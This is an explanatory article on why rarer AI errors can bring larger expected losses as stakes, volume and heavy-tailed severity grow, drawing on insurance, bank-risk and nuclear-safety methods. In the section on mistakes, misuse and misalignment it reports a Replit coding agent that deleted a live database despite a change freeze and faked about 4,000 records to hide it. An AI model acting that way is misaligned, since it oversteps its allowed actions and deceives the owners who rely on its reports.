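# Why rarer AI errors can bring larger expected losses as delegated stakes grow

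## The claim and the terms it uses

People and organisations delegate decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, from answering customers' questions to placing orders and moving money. Some of those decisions are wrong, and the errors can lose money, harm people's health or kill them. The expected loss is a common measure of this danger. It is the average loss, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. It depends on how often a system errs and how much each error loses, so it can rise even as errors become rarer. For example, a system that errs on 1% of decisions, where each error costs $1,000, loses $10 per decision on average. A more reliable system that errs on only 0.1% of decisions, but is given decisions where each error costs $100,000, loses $100 per decision on average, ten times as much.

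The example is crude, since it supposes that every error goes unnoticed and destroys the whole sum. The general argument behind it runs as follows:

1. The error rates of AI systems fall.
2. As error rates fall, people delegate decisions with higher stakes.
3. Stakes rise by a larger factor than error rates fall.
4. Therefore the expected loss per decision rises.

Only the step from the premises to the conclusion is arithmetic. In any kind of decision, dividing the error rate by ten and multiplying the stakes by a hundred multiplies the average loss by ten, provided that the same share of errors goes uncaught and those errors destroy the same share of what is at stake. Premises 1 to 3 are empirical, and any of them could be false. The conclusion depends most on premise 3. If the stakes in the example had risen only to $10,000, the average loss would have stayed at $10, and if they had risen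 only to $5,000, it would have fallen to $5.

Premise 2 has a weaker and a stronger reading. The weaker one is that stakes rise as errors become rarer, but for a separate reason, such as companies wanting to save on staff. The stronger one is that people delegate more *because* they have seen fewer errors. The conclusion follows either way, but the stronger reading makes losses harder to reduce, because each gain in accuracy causes some of the rise in stakes that offsets it.

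### Where the argument comes from

Insurers care about this question because they must price the losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents (systems that plan and act with little or no human oversight), says that incidents per unit of use appear to be falling, while the upper bound of the loss from a single incident appears to be rising as people put AI to more consequential uses. These claims are close to premises 1 and 2. They do not establish premise 3, because a higher upper bound does not by itself raise the average loss, since losses near the bound may be too rare to matter much. The report says only that rare, severe events *could* come to dominate expected loss if little effort goes into controlling them.

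Older writing on AI accidents mostly did not address this puzzle, because it did not expect errors to become rarer. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), a timeline of AI failures, predicted that failures and malicious incidents would become more frequent and more severe in proportion to the systems' capability. Arnold and Toner came closer to the puzzle in *AI Accidents* (2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They expected accidents to cause greater losses as machine learning entered hospitals, power plants and weapons platforms, and they allowed that later versions of the technology might be less accident-prone. They also warned that operators come to trust systems that seem to work reliably and stop monitoring them closely.

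In one of Arnold and Toner's invented scenarios, a shipping line fits its tankers with a vision system so good that captains sometimes skip posting a lookout. On a foggy night the system misses some half-submerged debris, and the ship spills carcinogenic chemicals off Florida. The system's reliability changes human behaviour much as premise 2 requires, but it removes a check on the decision without changing the decision's size. Arnold and Toner forecast that accidents would become "far more common and destructive" without new policy. Total accidents could rise even if the rate per use fell, since use grows too, but the brief does not distinguish the total from the rate.

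### The factors of expected loss

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, split the expected loss per decision into three factors. In the vocabulary used here:

*expected loss per decision = error rate × propagation probability × average severity*

The **error rate** is the share of delegated decisions or tasks that the system gets wrong. It means little unless the unit is specified, because the rate per step differs from the rate per task. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives a formula that relates the two. If each step has a probability *h* of a harmful action, a task of *T* steps has a probability of 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T* of at least one. With *h* at 0.1%, that probability is 9.5% for a task of 100 steps and 18.1% for a task of 200. The paper describes this growth as faster than proportional,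 but the formula gives slightly less than proportional growth. If the risk per step halves and the number of steps doubles, the error rate per task stays almost the same.

The error rate also depends on which decisions people actually delegate. A system can improve on a fixed test while its error rate in use rises because its users have moved on to harder cases. Srivastava and Sah's model excludes this kind of problem by assuming that the probability of failure does not depend on how much an organisation automates. They concede that the assumption may fail, for instance when an automated system handles more decisions and so meets more unusual ones. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a later framework for evaluating deployed AI, drops the assumption and makes every factor specific to the system as configured, with its tools, permissions and safeguards.

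**Stakes** are the most that could be lost if a given decision goes wrong, and people set them at least in part. AI systems in 2021 could do harm only with the power that people put directly in their control, according to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021). This still holds for a system that errs while staying within its access. For example, capping a refund chatbot's payouts at $200 per request lowers the stakes without changing its error rate.

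**Severity** is the loss that an error causes once it has led to harm, so it can equal the stakes but not exceed them. The trading firm Knight Capital is a rough example. In August 2012 it installed new software with a configuration error that reactivated old code, and it lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah estimate that it could have lost at most $500 million. On that estimate, the stakes were $500 million and the severity was $440 million. A single loss doesn't establish the probability of failure, because a firm with a 1% chance of failure could have lost the same amount. Srivastava and Sah are therefore wrong to treat the actual loss as the expected loss and infer that the deployment had a 98% chance of failing.

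The **propagation probability** is the chance that an error is carried out and causes harm before anyone catches it. Srivastava and Sah show that it equals the chance that someone or something executes the faulty output, assuming that executing it always does harm. An organisation can therefore lower it without changing the model, by requiring approval, adding a way to halt the system or noticing failures sooner. Suppose a reviewer catches 95% of the errors on the $100,000 decisions in the opening example, and nobody reviews the small decisions. The average loss on the large decisions drops from $100 to $5, below the older, less accurate system's $10, so the argument's conclusion fails even though all three premises hold.

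In Srivastava and Sah's cost model, an organisation weighs the costs of running and overseeing the system against the expected loss. Error rate and severity affect its choice only through their product. The cheapest policy involves more checking when that product rises, and more automation and less checking when it falls. So if severity grows with the stakes, and the costs of automation and oversight stay the same, an organisation minimising its costs would tighten its checks in the situation that premise 3 describes. The argument is strongest where organisations fail to tighten their checks because they misjudge the stakes, checking is slow or expensive, or somebody else bears the loss.

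Catching an error should count only once in this accounting. Stopping a wrong payment before it leaves the bank lowers the propagation probability, while recovering the money afterwards lowers the severity.

### Four losses that can move apart

"Losses are rising" can mean at least four things. *Loss per decision* is the quantity in the numbered argument. *Total loss* is the sum over all decisions, so it depends on how much people use the system. Trout and colleagues accordingly base their insurance premium on severity times probability times usage. *Excess loss* is the expected loss from the AI system's decisions minus what a human would have lost on the same decisions. Srivastava uses a similar difference against a stated baseline and notes that it can be negative. *Loss relative to benefit* compares the expected loss with the gains from delegation.

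Suppose, in the opening example, that a company delegates 10,000 of the small decisions in one year and, with the better system, 500 of the large ones in the next. Its staff would have made errors on 0.8% of the small decisions and 0.5% of the large ones. Delegating gains the company 2% of the sum involved. All these figures are invented.

| Expected loss | Older system, $1,000 decisions | Better system, $100,000 decisions |
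|---|---|---|
| Per decision | $10 | $100 |
| Total for the year | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Excess over a human, per decision | $2 more | $400 less |
| Relative to benefit | 50% | 5% |

Loss per decision has risen tenfold, while every other measure has improved. Different figures could reverse the improvement in the lower rows. With 5,000 large decisions instead of 500, the total loss would be $500,000, five times the earlier year's.

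Excess loss is harder to increase. If the system errs less often than a person would on the same decisions, and its errors go undetected as often and cause as much loss as a person's, then raising the stakes makes excess loss more negative, and keeping the large decisions with staff leads to larger expected losses than delegating them. Anyone who claims that excess loss rises enough to do net harm has to show that the system does worse than people on high-stakes decisions, or that its errors cause more loss or are harder to catch.

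Whether loss rises relative to benefit depends on what the benefit is. Loss per dollar at stake falls whenever the error rate falls, other things equal. If the gain from delegating grows in proportion to the stakes, as the 2% gain does, the ratio of loss to benefit falls too. But if the benefit is $30 of saved staff time on every decision, large or small, the ratio rises from a third to more than three, and the company loses money on average on each large decision it delegates. The ratio also doesn't show who bears the loss, which may fall on a customer while the company keeps the saving.

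### Mistakes, misuse and misalignment

The argument concerns honest mistakes by systems that people use as intended. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on severe risks from advanced AI, distinguishes mistakes from misuse and misalignment by who, if anyone, intends or knows of the harm. In a mistake, the system causes harm without realising it. In misuse, the user instructs the system to do harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend.

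*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) includes a well-known mistake by Air Canada's chatbot among its case studies. A customer asked about reduced fares for a family funeral, and the chatbot told him he could apply for a refund within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. He bought a full-fare ticket, but the airline refused the refund because its policy ruled out claims after travel, and he took the airline to a tribunal. As an example of misuse, *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) cites state-sponsored hackers who used ChatGPT in phishing attacks, which trick people into giving up access or information. As an alignment failure, Trout and colleagues list a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite orders to freeze all changes, and faked some 4,000 records to cover up the deletion.

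The Replit case shows how hard it can be to separate a mistake from misalignment. Trout and colleagues count misunderstandings of an instruction as alignment failures, whereas the Google DeepMind definition requires that the system know what it is doing. Under that definition, the deletion alone might have been a mistake, though the faked records are hard to read that way. The database's owner suffers the same loss in either case, but the cause affects how far an error rate can be trusted. Nobody chooses when an honest mistake happens, so its past frequency in ordinary use is some evidence of its future frequency. Past rates are a weaker guide to misuse, because attackers look for weak spots and, as Srivastava notes, the number of attempts depends on the system and its safeguards.

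The argument also excludes harm that involves no error, since lower error rates don't affect it. Hoffmann calls one form of this "integration harm," in which a system does what its makers intended in a setting where doing so hurts people.

Shah and colleagues doubt that AI mistakes deserve this much attention. They expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well against AI mistakes as it does against human ones. They judge severe harm from mistakes significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, and leave mistakes out of their main programme. By severe harm they mean incidents that significantly harm humanity. Expected losses could multiply many times over without reaching that threshold, so their judgement and the numbered argument can both be right. They still recommend some measures against mistakes, including improving AI capabilities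 and keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes. If the causal reading of premise 2 is correct, the first measure will make the second harder to carry out, because people will be less willing to keep better systems away from the most important decisions.

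## When expected losses rise although errors become rarer

Premise 3 of the numbered argument is that stakes rise by a larger factor than error rates fall. Checking it requires knowing which rates to compare, and over which decisions. Srivastava and Sah's three factors are a natural place to start, but their formula rests on assumptions that may fail when people change how they use a system.

### Why the three factors multiply

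Srivastava and Sah derive the formula by splitting decisions into those that end in harm and those that don't. They assume that a decision without harm loses nothing, so the expected loss per decision is the probability of harm times the average severity of the harms that occur. They also assume that only a failure can lead to harm, so the probability of harm is the probability of a failure times the probability that a failure causes harm. Finally, they assume that automation does not change the probability of failure, so they can use one error rate for every deployment of a system.

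In a worked example with invented figures, a lender runs 1,000 loan applications a month through an AI system. The system fails on 3% of them, and a failure that causes harm costs $50,000 on average. With little human oversight, 85% of failures go through, so the expected loss is 0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000, or $1,275 per application. If people review every approval above $10,000, only 15% of failures go through, and the expected loss falls to $225 per application. The expected monthly loss is therefore $1.275 million in the first case and $225,000 in the second.

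That multiplication is valid even when errors are not independent because, as Srivastava points out, expected losses still add up as long as no loss is counted twice. Suppose a model makes 1,000 decisions for a company, each with a 1% chance of losing $1,000. The expected total is $10,000 whether the errors occur independently or a single shared fault makes all 1,000 decisions fail. With the shared fault, the company has a 99% chance of losing nothing and a 1% chance of losing $1 million, which it may not survive. Srivastava therefore asks organisations to also examine a "stressed loss", the loss in a severe but plausible scenario, with no probability attached.

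Volume alone can make total losses large even when each unit carries little risk. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, gives the example of a car with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of killing someone through a technical fault. If the maker sells 1,000 cars, the fault kills one person per century on average. If it sells 10 million, the fault kills an average of 100 people a year, although each car is just as safe.

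### The break-even condition

Four quantities therefore determine the total:

*total loss per year = decisions per year × error rate × propagation probability × average severity*

Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the growth rates of the four quantities add. It is easiest to count growth in doublings. A quantity that doubles every six months goes through two doublings a year, and one with a doubling time of *T* years goes through 1/*T*. A halving counts as minus one doubling. If the propagation probability stays fixed, total loss rises when

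*1/(doubling time of volume) + 1/(doubling time of severity) > 1/(halving time of the error rate)*

At the **break-even condition**, growth in volume and severity exactly offsets the fall in the error rate, so total loss stays constant. Loss per decision doesn't depend on volume, so it rises whenever severity doubles faster than the error rate halves.

Suppose the error rate halves every year while severity triples. Loss per decision then grows by half each year, because ½ × 3 is 1.5. If every error causes harm, a system with a 1% error rate and an average severity of $1,000 loses $10 per decision. Three years later, its error rate is 0.125% and its average severity is $27,000, so it loses $33.75 per decision. Severity doubles every 7.6 months, or about 1.58 times a year, while the error rate halves once a year. The difference is 0.58 doublings a year, so loss per decision doubles about every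 20 months.

The rates differ between the table's rows, but every row starts with a loss of $10 per decision and 10,000 decisions a year, or $100,000 annually.

| Error rate, yearly change | Severity, yearly change | Volume, yearly change | Loss per decision after three years | Total yearly loss after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 0.5 | × 3 | none | $33.75 | $337,500 |
| × 0.5 | × 2 | none | $10.00 | $100,000 |
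| × 0.5 | × 2 | × 2 | $10.00 | $800,000 |
| × 0.5 | × 1.5 | × 1.5 | $4.22 | $142,000 |
| × 0.75 | × 1.5 | none | $14.24 | $142,000 |
| × 0.1 | × 3 | × 3 | $0.27 | $72,900 |

When severity and volume each grow by half every year and the error rate halves annually, loss per decision falls by more than half over three years, yet total loss rises by 42%. A company that tracks loss per decision would see steady improvement even as its insurer paid out more each year. Fast growth in stakes and use does not always raise total loss, however. In the last row, the error rate falls tenfold every year, so total loss shrinks even though stakes and volume both triple annually. All these rates are hypothetical, and only deployment records could show which row is realistic.

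An error rate can in principle keep halving, but stakes can't grow forever because they have a ceiling, such as everything a company could lose. Suppose severity in the first row stops growing at $1 million. It would reach that level after about 6.3 years, when loss per decision would peak at about $128. The loss would then halve every year and fall below the original $10 in less than four more years. The error rate might instead reach a floor first, for example because some cases are too ambiguous for any system to decide reliably. Loss per decision would then grow as fast as severity. Forecasting therefore requires estimating which limit comes first, as well as knowing the current growth rates.

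Changes in the propagation probability also affect expected loss. The lender in Srivastava and Sah's example cuts this probability from 85% to 15% by introducing review, which reduces losses as much as halving the error rate 2.5 times would. That would offset a little over four years of 50% annual growth in stakes. But the gain is one-off unless reviewers catch a growing share of errors, and people may instead check less as a system becomes more reliable. There is also a limit to how much weaker checking can raise losses, because a probability can't exceed one. If 15% of errors get through now, abandoning review would multiply expected loss by at most 6.7.

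### When errors concentrate on the largest decisions

Multiplying a system's average error rate by the average stakes of its decisions correctly estimates expected loss only if error rates and stakes are uncorrelated, as when the system errs equally often on small and large decisions.

In a hypothetical example, a system makes 99 decisions worth $100 each, with a 0.1% chance of error on each, and one decision worth $1 million, with a 2% chance of error. Nobody catches the errors, and each one loses the full amount at stake. Multiplying the average error rate (0.119%) by the average stakes ($10,099) gives an estimated expected loss of about $12 per decision. But the large decision alone has an expected loss of $20,000, and the 99 small ones together add only $9.90. The true expected loss is therefore about $200 per decision, nearly 17 times the estimate.

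The gap is the covariance between error probability and stakes, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together across decisions:

*expected loss = average error rate × average stakes + covariance*

In the example, the covariance accounts for $188 of the $200. It would be negative if the system erred on the million-dollar decision only 0.01% of the time, perhaps because its developers had tested such cases especially carefully. The true expected loss would then be $1.10 per decision, while the product of the averages would be about $10. That product is too low when large decisions are harder for the system than small ones, and too high when they are easier. Large decisions might be harder because they are unusual, or easier because they come with better documentation.

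With a positive covariance, expected loss can stay the same while errors become much rarer. Suppose a new version of the system cuts the error rate on the $100 decisions from 0.1% to 0.01% but does no better on the large one. The average error rate falls by three quarters, but the expected loss falls by less than a tenth of 1%. If the error rate on the large decision also rises from 2% to 2.5%, the average error rate still falls by about 70%, but the expected loss rises to $250 per decision. This increase doesn't require premise 2 or premise 3, because the delegated decisions are no larger than before.

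Srivastava and Sah's formula is correct in these cases if the severity term is the average over errors that caused harm rather than over all decisions. For the original system, that average is about $168,000, far above the average stakes of $10,099, because the large decision accounts for a sixth of the expected errors. Multiplying it by the error rate of 0.119% gives the correct expected loss of $200.

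Average severity can also mislead by rising when the stakes of every decision stay the same. If the new version removes most of the small errors but still errs 2% of the time on the large decision, average severity rises from $168,000 to about $669,000. A similar shift occurs in Srivastava's invented comparison of safeguards, where an independent check on an agent's spending limit lowers the propagation probability from 80% to 1% and the expected loss from 1.92 to 0.028 currency units per session. Average severity still rises from 60 to 70, because the harms that get through are the larger ones. A record of incidents that grow rarer and more severe is therefore weak evidence that stakes are rising, since better systems and better checks could produce the same record by removing the small incidents.

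Weighting each decision by its stakes before averaging the error rates avoids most of these problems. An error rate on a $1 million decision then counts 10,000 times as much as one on a $100 decision. In the original example, the stakes-weighted error rate is 1.98%, and multiplying it by the average stakes gives the correct expected loss of $200. The break-even condition holds exactly if its right-hand side uses the halving time of the weighted rate and its severity term uses the growth of average stakes. This also requires that the share of errors caught and the share of the stakes that an error destroys stay constant across decisions and over time. An ordinary accuracy score counts every test question equally, so it corresponds to the unweighted error rate of 0.119%, which may fall much faster than the weighted rate.

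### Whether automation changes the error rate

The formula's weakest assumption is that automation doesn't change the probability of failure. Srivastava and Sah expect a busier automated system to encounter more unusual cases, which would make a comparison across deployments overstate how much harm automation adds. Organisations may also test a highly automated system more rigorously, which would make its errors rarer and lead the comparison to understate that harm. In the Knight Capital case, though, they suggest that heavy automation may have discouraged thorough testing before the launch. This is all still conjecture, because the paper leaves the measurements to future work.

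Automating harder cases could make expected loss per decision rise instead of fall. Suppose a system's error rate on a fixed set of tests halves every year while the average loss per error grows by half. If the error rate in use also halved, expected loss per decision would fall by a quarter each year. But suppose users also automate harder cases, which alone raises the error rate in use by 40% a year. The error rate in use then falls by only 30% a year, and expected loss per decision grows by 5% a year.

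In R-BED, Srivastava makes each factor specific to the configured system, so the formula follows from the definition of conditional probability and holds whether or not automation affects the error rate. But this makes the formula less useful for prediction, because nobody can apply one configuration's error rate to another without further evidence. For example, if a company raises a customer-service agent's refund limit, it creates a new configuration that needs its own estimates. Srivastava therefore describes the formula as an identity, not a validated forecasting model.

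The revision also affects what Srivastava and Sah call risk elasticity, the percentage change in expected loss for each 1% increase in automation. In their original model, automation changes expected loss only through the propagation probability. Without that assumption, elasticity has two more terms, one for automation's effect on the error rate and one for its effect on severity. In the lending example, moving from low to high automation raises the expected loss from $225 to $1,275 per application. If it also raised the failure rate from 3% to 4%, the loss would be $1,700. If the lender also automated larger loans, raising average severity to $75,000, the loss would be $2,550. Srivastava and Sah leave open whether more automated systems end up in higher-stakes fields, which is the most important gap in their model for the argument about delegated stakes.

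### How safety engineers limit frequency and consequence

Engineers who design reactors, chemical plants and flood defences have long had to decide how rare a large accident must be. Griesmeyer and Okrent's 1981 review for the US Department of Energy, *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria*, traces one influential answer to a paper F. R. Farmer presented at an International Atomic Energy Agency symposium on reactor siting and containment. In 1967 Farmer proposed a limit line on a graph of accident size against frequency, with both axes rising in factors of ten. He measured an accident's size by the amount of radioactive iodine it would release. Any accident whose estimated frequency lay above the line would be unacceptable.

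The slope of such a line determines how much rarer a larger accident has to be. With a slope of −1, an accident ten times as large must be ten times as rare, so frequency times consequence stays constant along the line. Farmer's line had a slope of −1.5, so an accident ten times as large had to be about 32 times as rare. Large accidents on his line therefore contributed less to expected harm than small ones. Later British papers used a slope of −1. Beattie (1975) used Farmer's line to calculate the highest risk that a reactor conforming to it would pose to any member of the public.

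A slope of −1 is the break-even condition, where expected loss stays constant. If stakes double every year, the frequency of harmful errors has to halve every year to keep to this slope. A steeper slope requires expected loss to fall as stakes grow. On Farmer's slope, the frequency would have to halve every eight months. In the argument's opening example, stakes rose a hundredfold and errors became ten times rarer. That improvement was too small for either slope, since a slope of −1 would have required errors to become 100 times rarer, and Farmer's slope 1,000 times rarer.

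Limit lines also have to account for volume, since they usually cap accidents per year, not per decision. A draft Canadian standard of 1978, described by Griesmeyer and Okrent, required reactor operators to add up the predicted rates of all failures in each band of radiation dose and compare the sum with the limit. Without that step, a plant could have hundreds of faults that each stayed under the line but together exceeded it. Serious failures causing a dose of up to 0.05 rem, a unit of radiation dose, could total at most one per ten years, and those causing between 0.05 and 0.5 rem at most one per hundred years. These limits applied before any credit for the reactor's special safety systems.

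The Dutch rule for hazardous installations limits the yearly probability of an accident that kills *n* or more people. According to a TU Delft textbook, the limit has the general form *C*/*n*^α, where *C* sets the height of the limit line and α its steepness. The Netherlands uses *C* = 0.001 and α = 2, so an accident with ten or more deaths may have a yearly probability of at most 1 in 100,000, and one with 100 or more deaths at most 1 in 10 million. The textbook also shows how one might derive a limit for each site from a national limit. In that calculation, *C* is inversely proportional to the number of sites, so if the number of sites doubles, each one may have only half the accident probability. By analogy, a company that runs twice as many copies of an AI agent would need to halve the frequency of harmful errors per copy.

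People disagree about whether the line should be steeper than −1. Those who favour a steeper line argue that people object more to 1,000 deaths in one disaster than to 1,000 separate deaths. TU Delft compares an installation that has a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing one person with another that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100. Both kill an average of 0.01 people a year, but the standard deviation of the yearly toll (its spread around the average) is about ten times as large for the second. Dutch flood-defence advisers proposed a criterion for the whole country that adds three standard deviations to the average, which would penalise the second installation far more heavily.

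Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has been more sceptical. It took the country's published criterion for multiple deaths as one point on a line with a slope of −1. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document for inspectors of major chemical hazards, says that research had cast doubt on giving large accidents extra mathematical weight, and tells inspectors to rely on the expected number of deaths instead. *Risk aversion in risk acceptance criteria*, a study from the University of California, Los Angeles, shows that a slope steeper than −1 expresses a weaker attitude than what decision theorists call risk aversion. It also shows that the boundary could be a curve, as long as it was steeper than −1 everywhere.

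HSE does not rely on averages for everything. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* objects that weighing costs against benefits sets no upper bound on risk, and holds that society rejects some hazards because "the consequences are too extreme, however small the likelihood". On that view, a company might have to keep an AI system away from certain decisions even if its expected loss were lower than a human's. Such a prohibition doesn't depend on the average, so the argument about expected loss neither supports nor contradicts it.

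*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) proposes applying thresholds of this general kind to the most capable AI systems. Companies would compare the estimated risk of developing or deploying a system with a limit set in advance, much as some already compare a model's measured capabilities with predefined thresholds. A system above the limit might need a regulator's approval or further tests by outside evaluators. The difference between risk and capability thresholds matters here because a system can become riskier when people give it larger decisions, even if its capabilities don't change.

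A strict limit is of little use if nobody can show that a system meets it. Griesmeyer and Okrent report that Bowen, who proposed a general limit on technological risks in the United Kingdom in 1975, opposed stricter frequency limits for possible disasters for this reason. He preferred to keep the limit at 1 in 100,000 per year and demand stronger evidence that a plant met it when the potential accident was very large. AI systems whose stakes grow quickly present the same difficulty. Srivastava calculates that 299 error-free trials are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that an error rate is below 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. The trials must be independent and representative of actual use. If a company with a 1% limit increases the stakes a hundredfold, a slope of −1 lowers the limit to 0.01%, and by the same formula the company would need about 30,000 error-free trials. On Farmer's slope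 it would need about 300,000, all on decisions like the ones it now wants to delegate.

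## Losses dominated by a few extreme events

The break-even condition treats average severity as one number that grows at a steady rate. In many fields, though, a few events cause most of the total loss. The average is then hard to measure, and it may rise much more slowly than the stakes. A common model of such losses is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss *X* exceeds an amount *x* is

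*P(X > x) = (θ/x)^α*

Here θ is the smallest possible loss, *x* is at least θ, and α is the **tail index**. Statisticians call this formula the survival function. A lower index means a heavier tail, which makes extreme losses more likely. If the smallest loss is $1,000 and the index is 1, one loss in ten exceeds $10,000 and one in a thousand exceeds $1 million. With an index of 2, only one in a million exceeds $1 million.

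If the index, α, exceeds 1, the mean loss is αθ/(α − 1). If the smallest loss, θ, is $1,000, the mean is $3,000 at an index of 1.5, $11,000 at 1.1 and $101,000 at 1.01. At an index of 1 or less, the mean is infinite. Suppose the index is 1 and losses are sorted into bands from $1,000 to $10,000, from $10,000 to $100,000, and so on. Each band is a tenth as likely as the one below it, but its losses are ten times as large, so every band adds the same amount to the mean, about $2,300. Because there are infinitely many bands, the sum has no limit. Below an index of 1, each band adds more than the one before.

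### How a higher ceiling changes the average

No actual loss is infinite. Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, give the example of a bank worth $10 billion. Losing $15 billion would affect the bank the same way as losing $10 billion, since either would ruin it, so every loss above $10 billion can count as $10 billion. This ceiling covers only the bank's own losses, and it would be higher if it included what customers and other banks lose in a collapse.

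For a delegated decision, the ceiling is the stakes, and it depends on what the system can affect. If every loss above a ceiling *H* counts as *H*, the average becomes finite at any tail index:

*average severity = θ × [(H/θ)^(1 − α) − α] / (1 − α)*

When the tail index is exactly 1, the expected loss is θ × [1 + ln(*H*/θ)], where θ is the smallest loss and *H* is the ceiling. Suppose θ is $1,000 and a company gives its system wider access, which raises *H* from $1 million to $1 billion.

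| Tail index | Average loss, $1 million ceiling | Average loss, $1 billion ceiling | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $2,937 | $2,998 | 1.02 times |
| 1 | $7,908 | $14,816 | 1.9 times |
| 0.5 | $62,246 | $1,999,000 | 32 times |

If the share of errors caught stays constant, the error rate must fall by the same factor as the average loss grows to keep expected losses from rising. When the ceiling rises a thousandfold, this takes a 2% reduction in errors at an index of 1.5, but a reduction by a factor of about 32 at an index of 0.5. The result changes little if losses above the ceiling are assumed never to occur, rather than being counted as equal to it. Under that assumption, a formula that Cirillo and Taleb use shows the average loss growing by factors of 1.03, 2.0 and 31.6 at indices of 1.5, 1 and 0.5.

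These figures weaken the numbered argument, which depends on the assumption that errors destroy the same share of what is at stake as the stakes grow. In the first row of the table, the ceiling rises a thousandfold and the average loss barely moves, so premise 3 could hold by a wide margin while expected loss fell. The assumption is reasonable when every loss grows with the stakes. When a refund agent moves from $50 orders to $5,000 orders, for example, all its mistakes get larger. If the smallest loss in the table also rose a thousandfold, from $1,000 to $1 million, so would the average, at any tail index. The tail index matters when mainly the worst losses grow. A coding agent that gains access to a company's live database might still make mostly trivial mistakes, with a small chance of a far worse one.

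Bank data show the same contrast on a smaller scale. Cirillo and Taleb calculated the average of the worst 1% of losses in several business lines for a bank assumed to be worth 100 billion. In corporate finance, where the estimated tail index is below 1, halving the bank's value reduced that average by 13%. In asset management, where the index is about 1.2, cutting the bank's value by 90% reduced the average by only 8%.

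At an index of 0.5, lowering the ceiling from $1 billion to $1 million reduces the average loss by 97%, as much as eliminating 97% of the errors would. An organisation with a heavy-tailed loss distribution may therefore gain more from restricting a system's access than from using a more accurate model. At an index of 1.5, the same restriction would barely reduce the average loss, though it would still rule out losses above $1 million.

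### Why past losses are a poor guide

When losses have a heavy tail, a company that averages its past losses instead of using these formulas will usually get too low a figure. In the middle row of the table, the tail index is 1 and the true average under the $1 billion ceiling is $14,816. Nearly half of that average comes from the amounts by which losses exceed $1 million, but only one loss in a thousand is that large. A company with 100 past losses has a 90% chance of never having had one that large, and in that case its losses would average about $6,900.

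Cirillo and Taleb simulated losses between 100 and 100 million with a tail index of 0.8. The true mean was 5,940, but one sample of 1,000 losses had a mean of 3,516, about 60% of the true value. The means of 1,000 such samples averaged 5,882, so the sample mean is not biased. Most samples underestimate the true mean because they miss the largest losses, and the few that include them greatly overestimate it. An organisation that decides how much to check from its own record of losses would therefore usually check too little.

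The ceiling was also not apparent from the simulated losses. When Cirillo and Taleb fitted an ordinary Pareto distribution to the same 1,000 losses, they estimated a tail index of 0.81, which implies an infinite mean, although no loss could exceed 100 million. Loss records can therefore help estimate the tail index, but the ceiling has to be determined from what the system can reach. If a company widens the system's access, its earlier records contain no losses above the old ceiling, so any estimate for larger losses is an extrapolation.

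Records of the largest loss can make a stable situation look as if it is deteriorating. Among *n* losses from a Pareto distribution with minimum θ and tail exponent α, the expected number above *x* is *n* × (θ/*x*)^α. This equals one when *x* is θ × *n*^(1/α), so the largest loss typically grows as *n*^(1/α) even if the distribution stays the same. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) gives the exact version, in which the largest of many independent losses, suitably rescaled, follows a Fréchet distribution.

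With a smallest loss of $1,000 and a tail index of 1, the largest of 1,000 losses is typically around $1 million and the largest of 10,000 around $10 million. At an index of 0.7, the same increase in the number of losses raises the largest from about $19 million to about $520 million, unless it reaches a ceiling first. The system and the stakes stay the same in both examples. If an AI system's error rate halves while its use grows twentyfold, it makes ten times as many errors, and at an index of 0.7 its largest loss would typically be 27 times as large. A record AI loss is therefore weak evidence that incidents are becoming more severe, unless it is larger than the growth in their number would explain.

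### Tail estimates from banks and other fields

The Hill estimator, one standard way to estimate a tail index, uses only the largest losses in a sample. It divides each of these losses by the smallest of them, averages the logarithms of the ratios, and divides 1 by that average. Chen and Wang suggest using roughly the top 1% to 5% of losses and checking that the estimate stays stable as the cut-off changes. Another method fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a more flexible version of the Pareto, to the losses above a high threshold.

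The best-known estimates are for banks' operational losses, which come from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. In *The modelling of operational risk* (2004), Moscadelli analysed more than 47,000 losses from 89 banks and fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest losses in each of eight business lines. In asset management, for example, the fit used 107 of 1,109 losses. The estimated tail indices ranged from 0.7 to 1.2, and six of the eight were below 1. Chen and Wang count two that were significantly below 1, while Cirillo and Taleb count three.

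In *Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk* (2006), Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin used published analyses to examine what infinite-mean models would imply for banks' risk management. In *Implications of Alternative Operational Risk Modeling Techniques*, De Fontnouvelle, Rosengren and Jordan analyzed each bank's losses separately. They found that a Pareto-type distribution, in which a few extreme losses can dominate the total, described losses well in most business lines and event types.

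Cirillo and Taleb later reworked Moscadelli's estimates with a ceiling on losses. For trading and sales, the average of the worst 1% of losses was almost nine times Moscadelli's estimate of their median. Half of those extreme losses are therefore far smaller than the average, which a bank would need to calculate its expected loss.

Chen and Wang's review collects estimates from many other fields. The right-hand column below shows how much the average loss in the earlier example, with a smallest loss of $1,000, would grow under each index if the ceiling rose from $1 million to $10 million.

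| Kind of loss | Estimated tail index | Growth in average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Banks' operational losses | 0.7 to 1.2 | 2.1 to 1.1 times |
| Cyber losses | 0.6 to 0.7 | 2.6 to 2.1 times |
| Detected fraud in firms | 0.65 | 2.3 times |
| Nuclear power accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 | 2.6 to 2.1 times |
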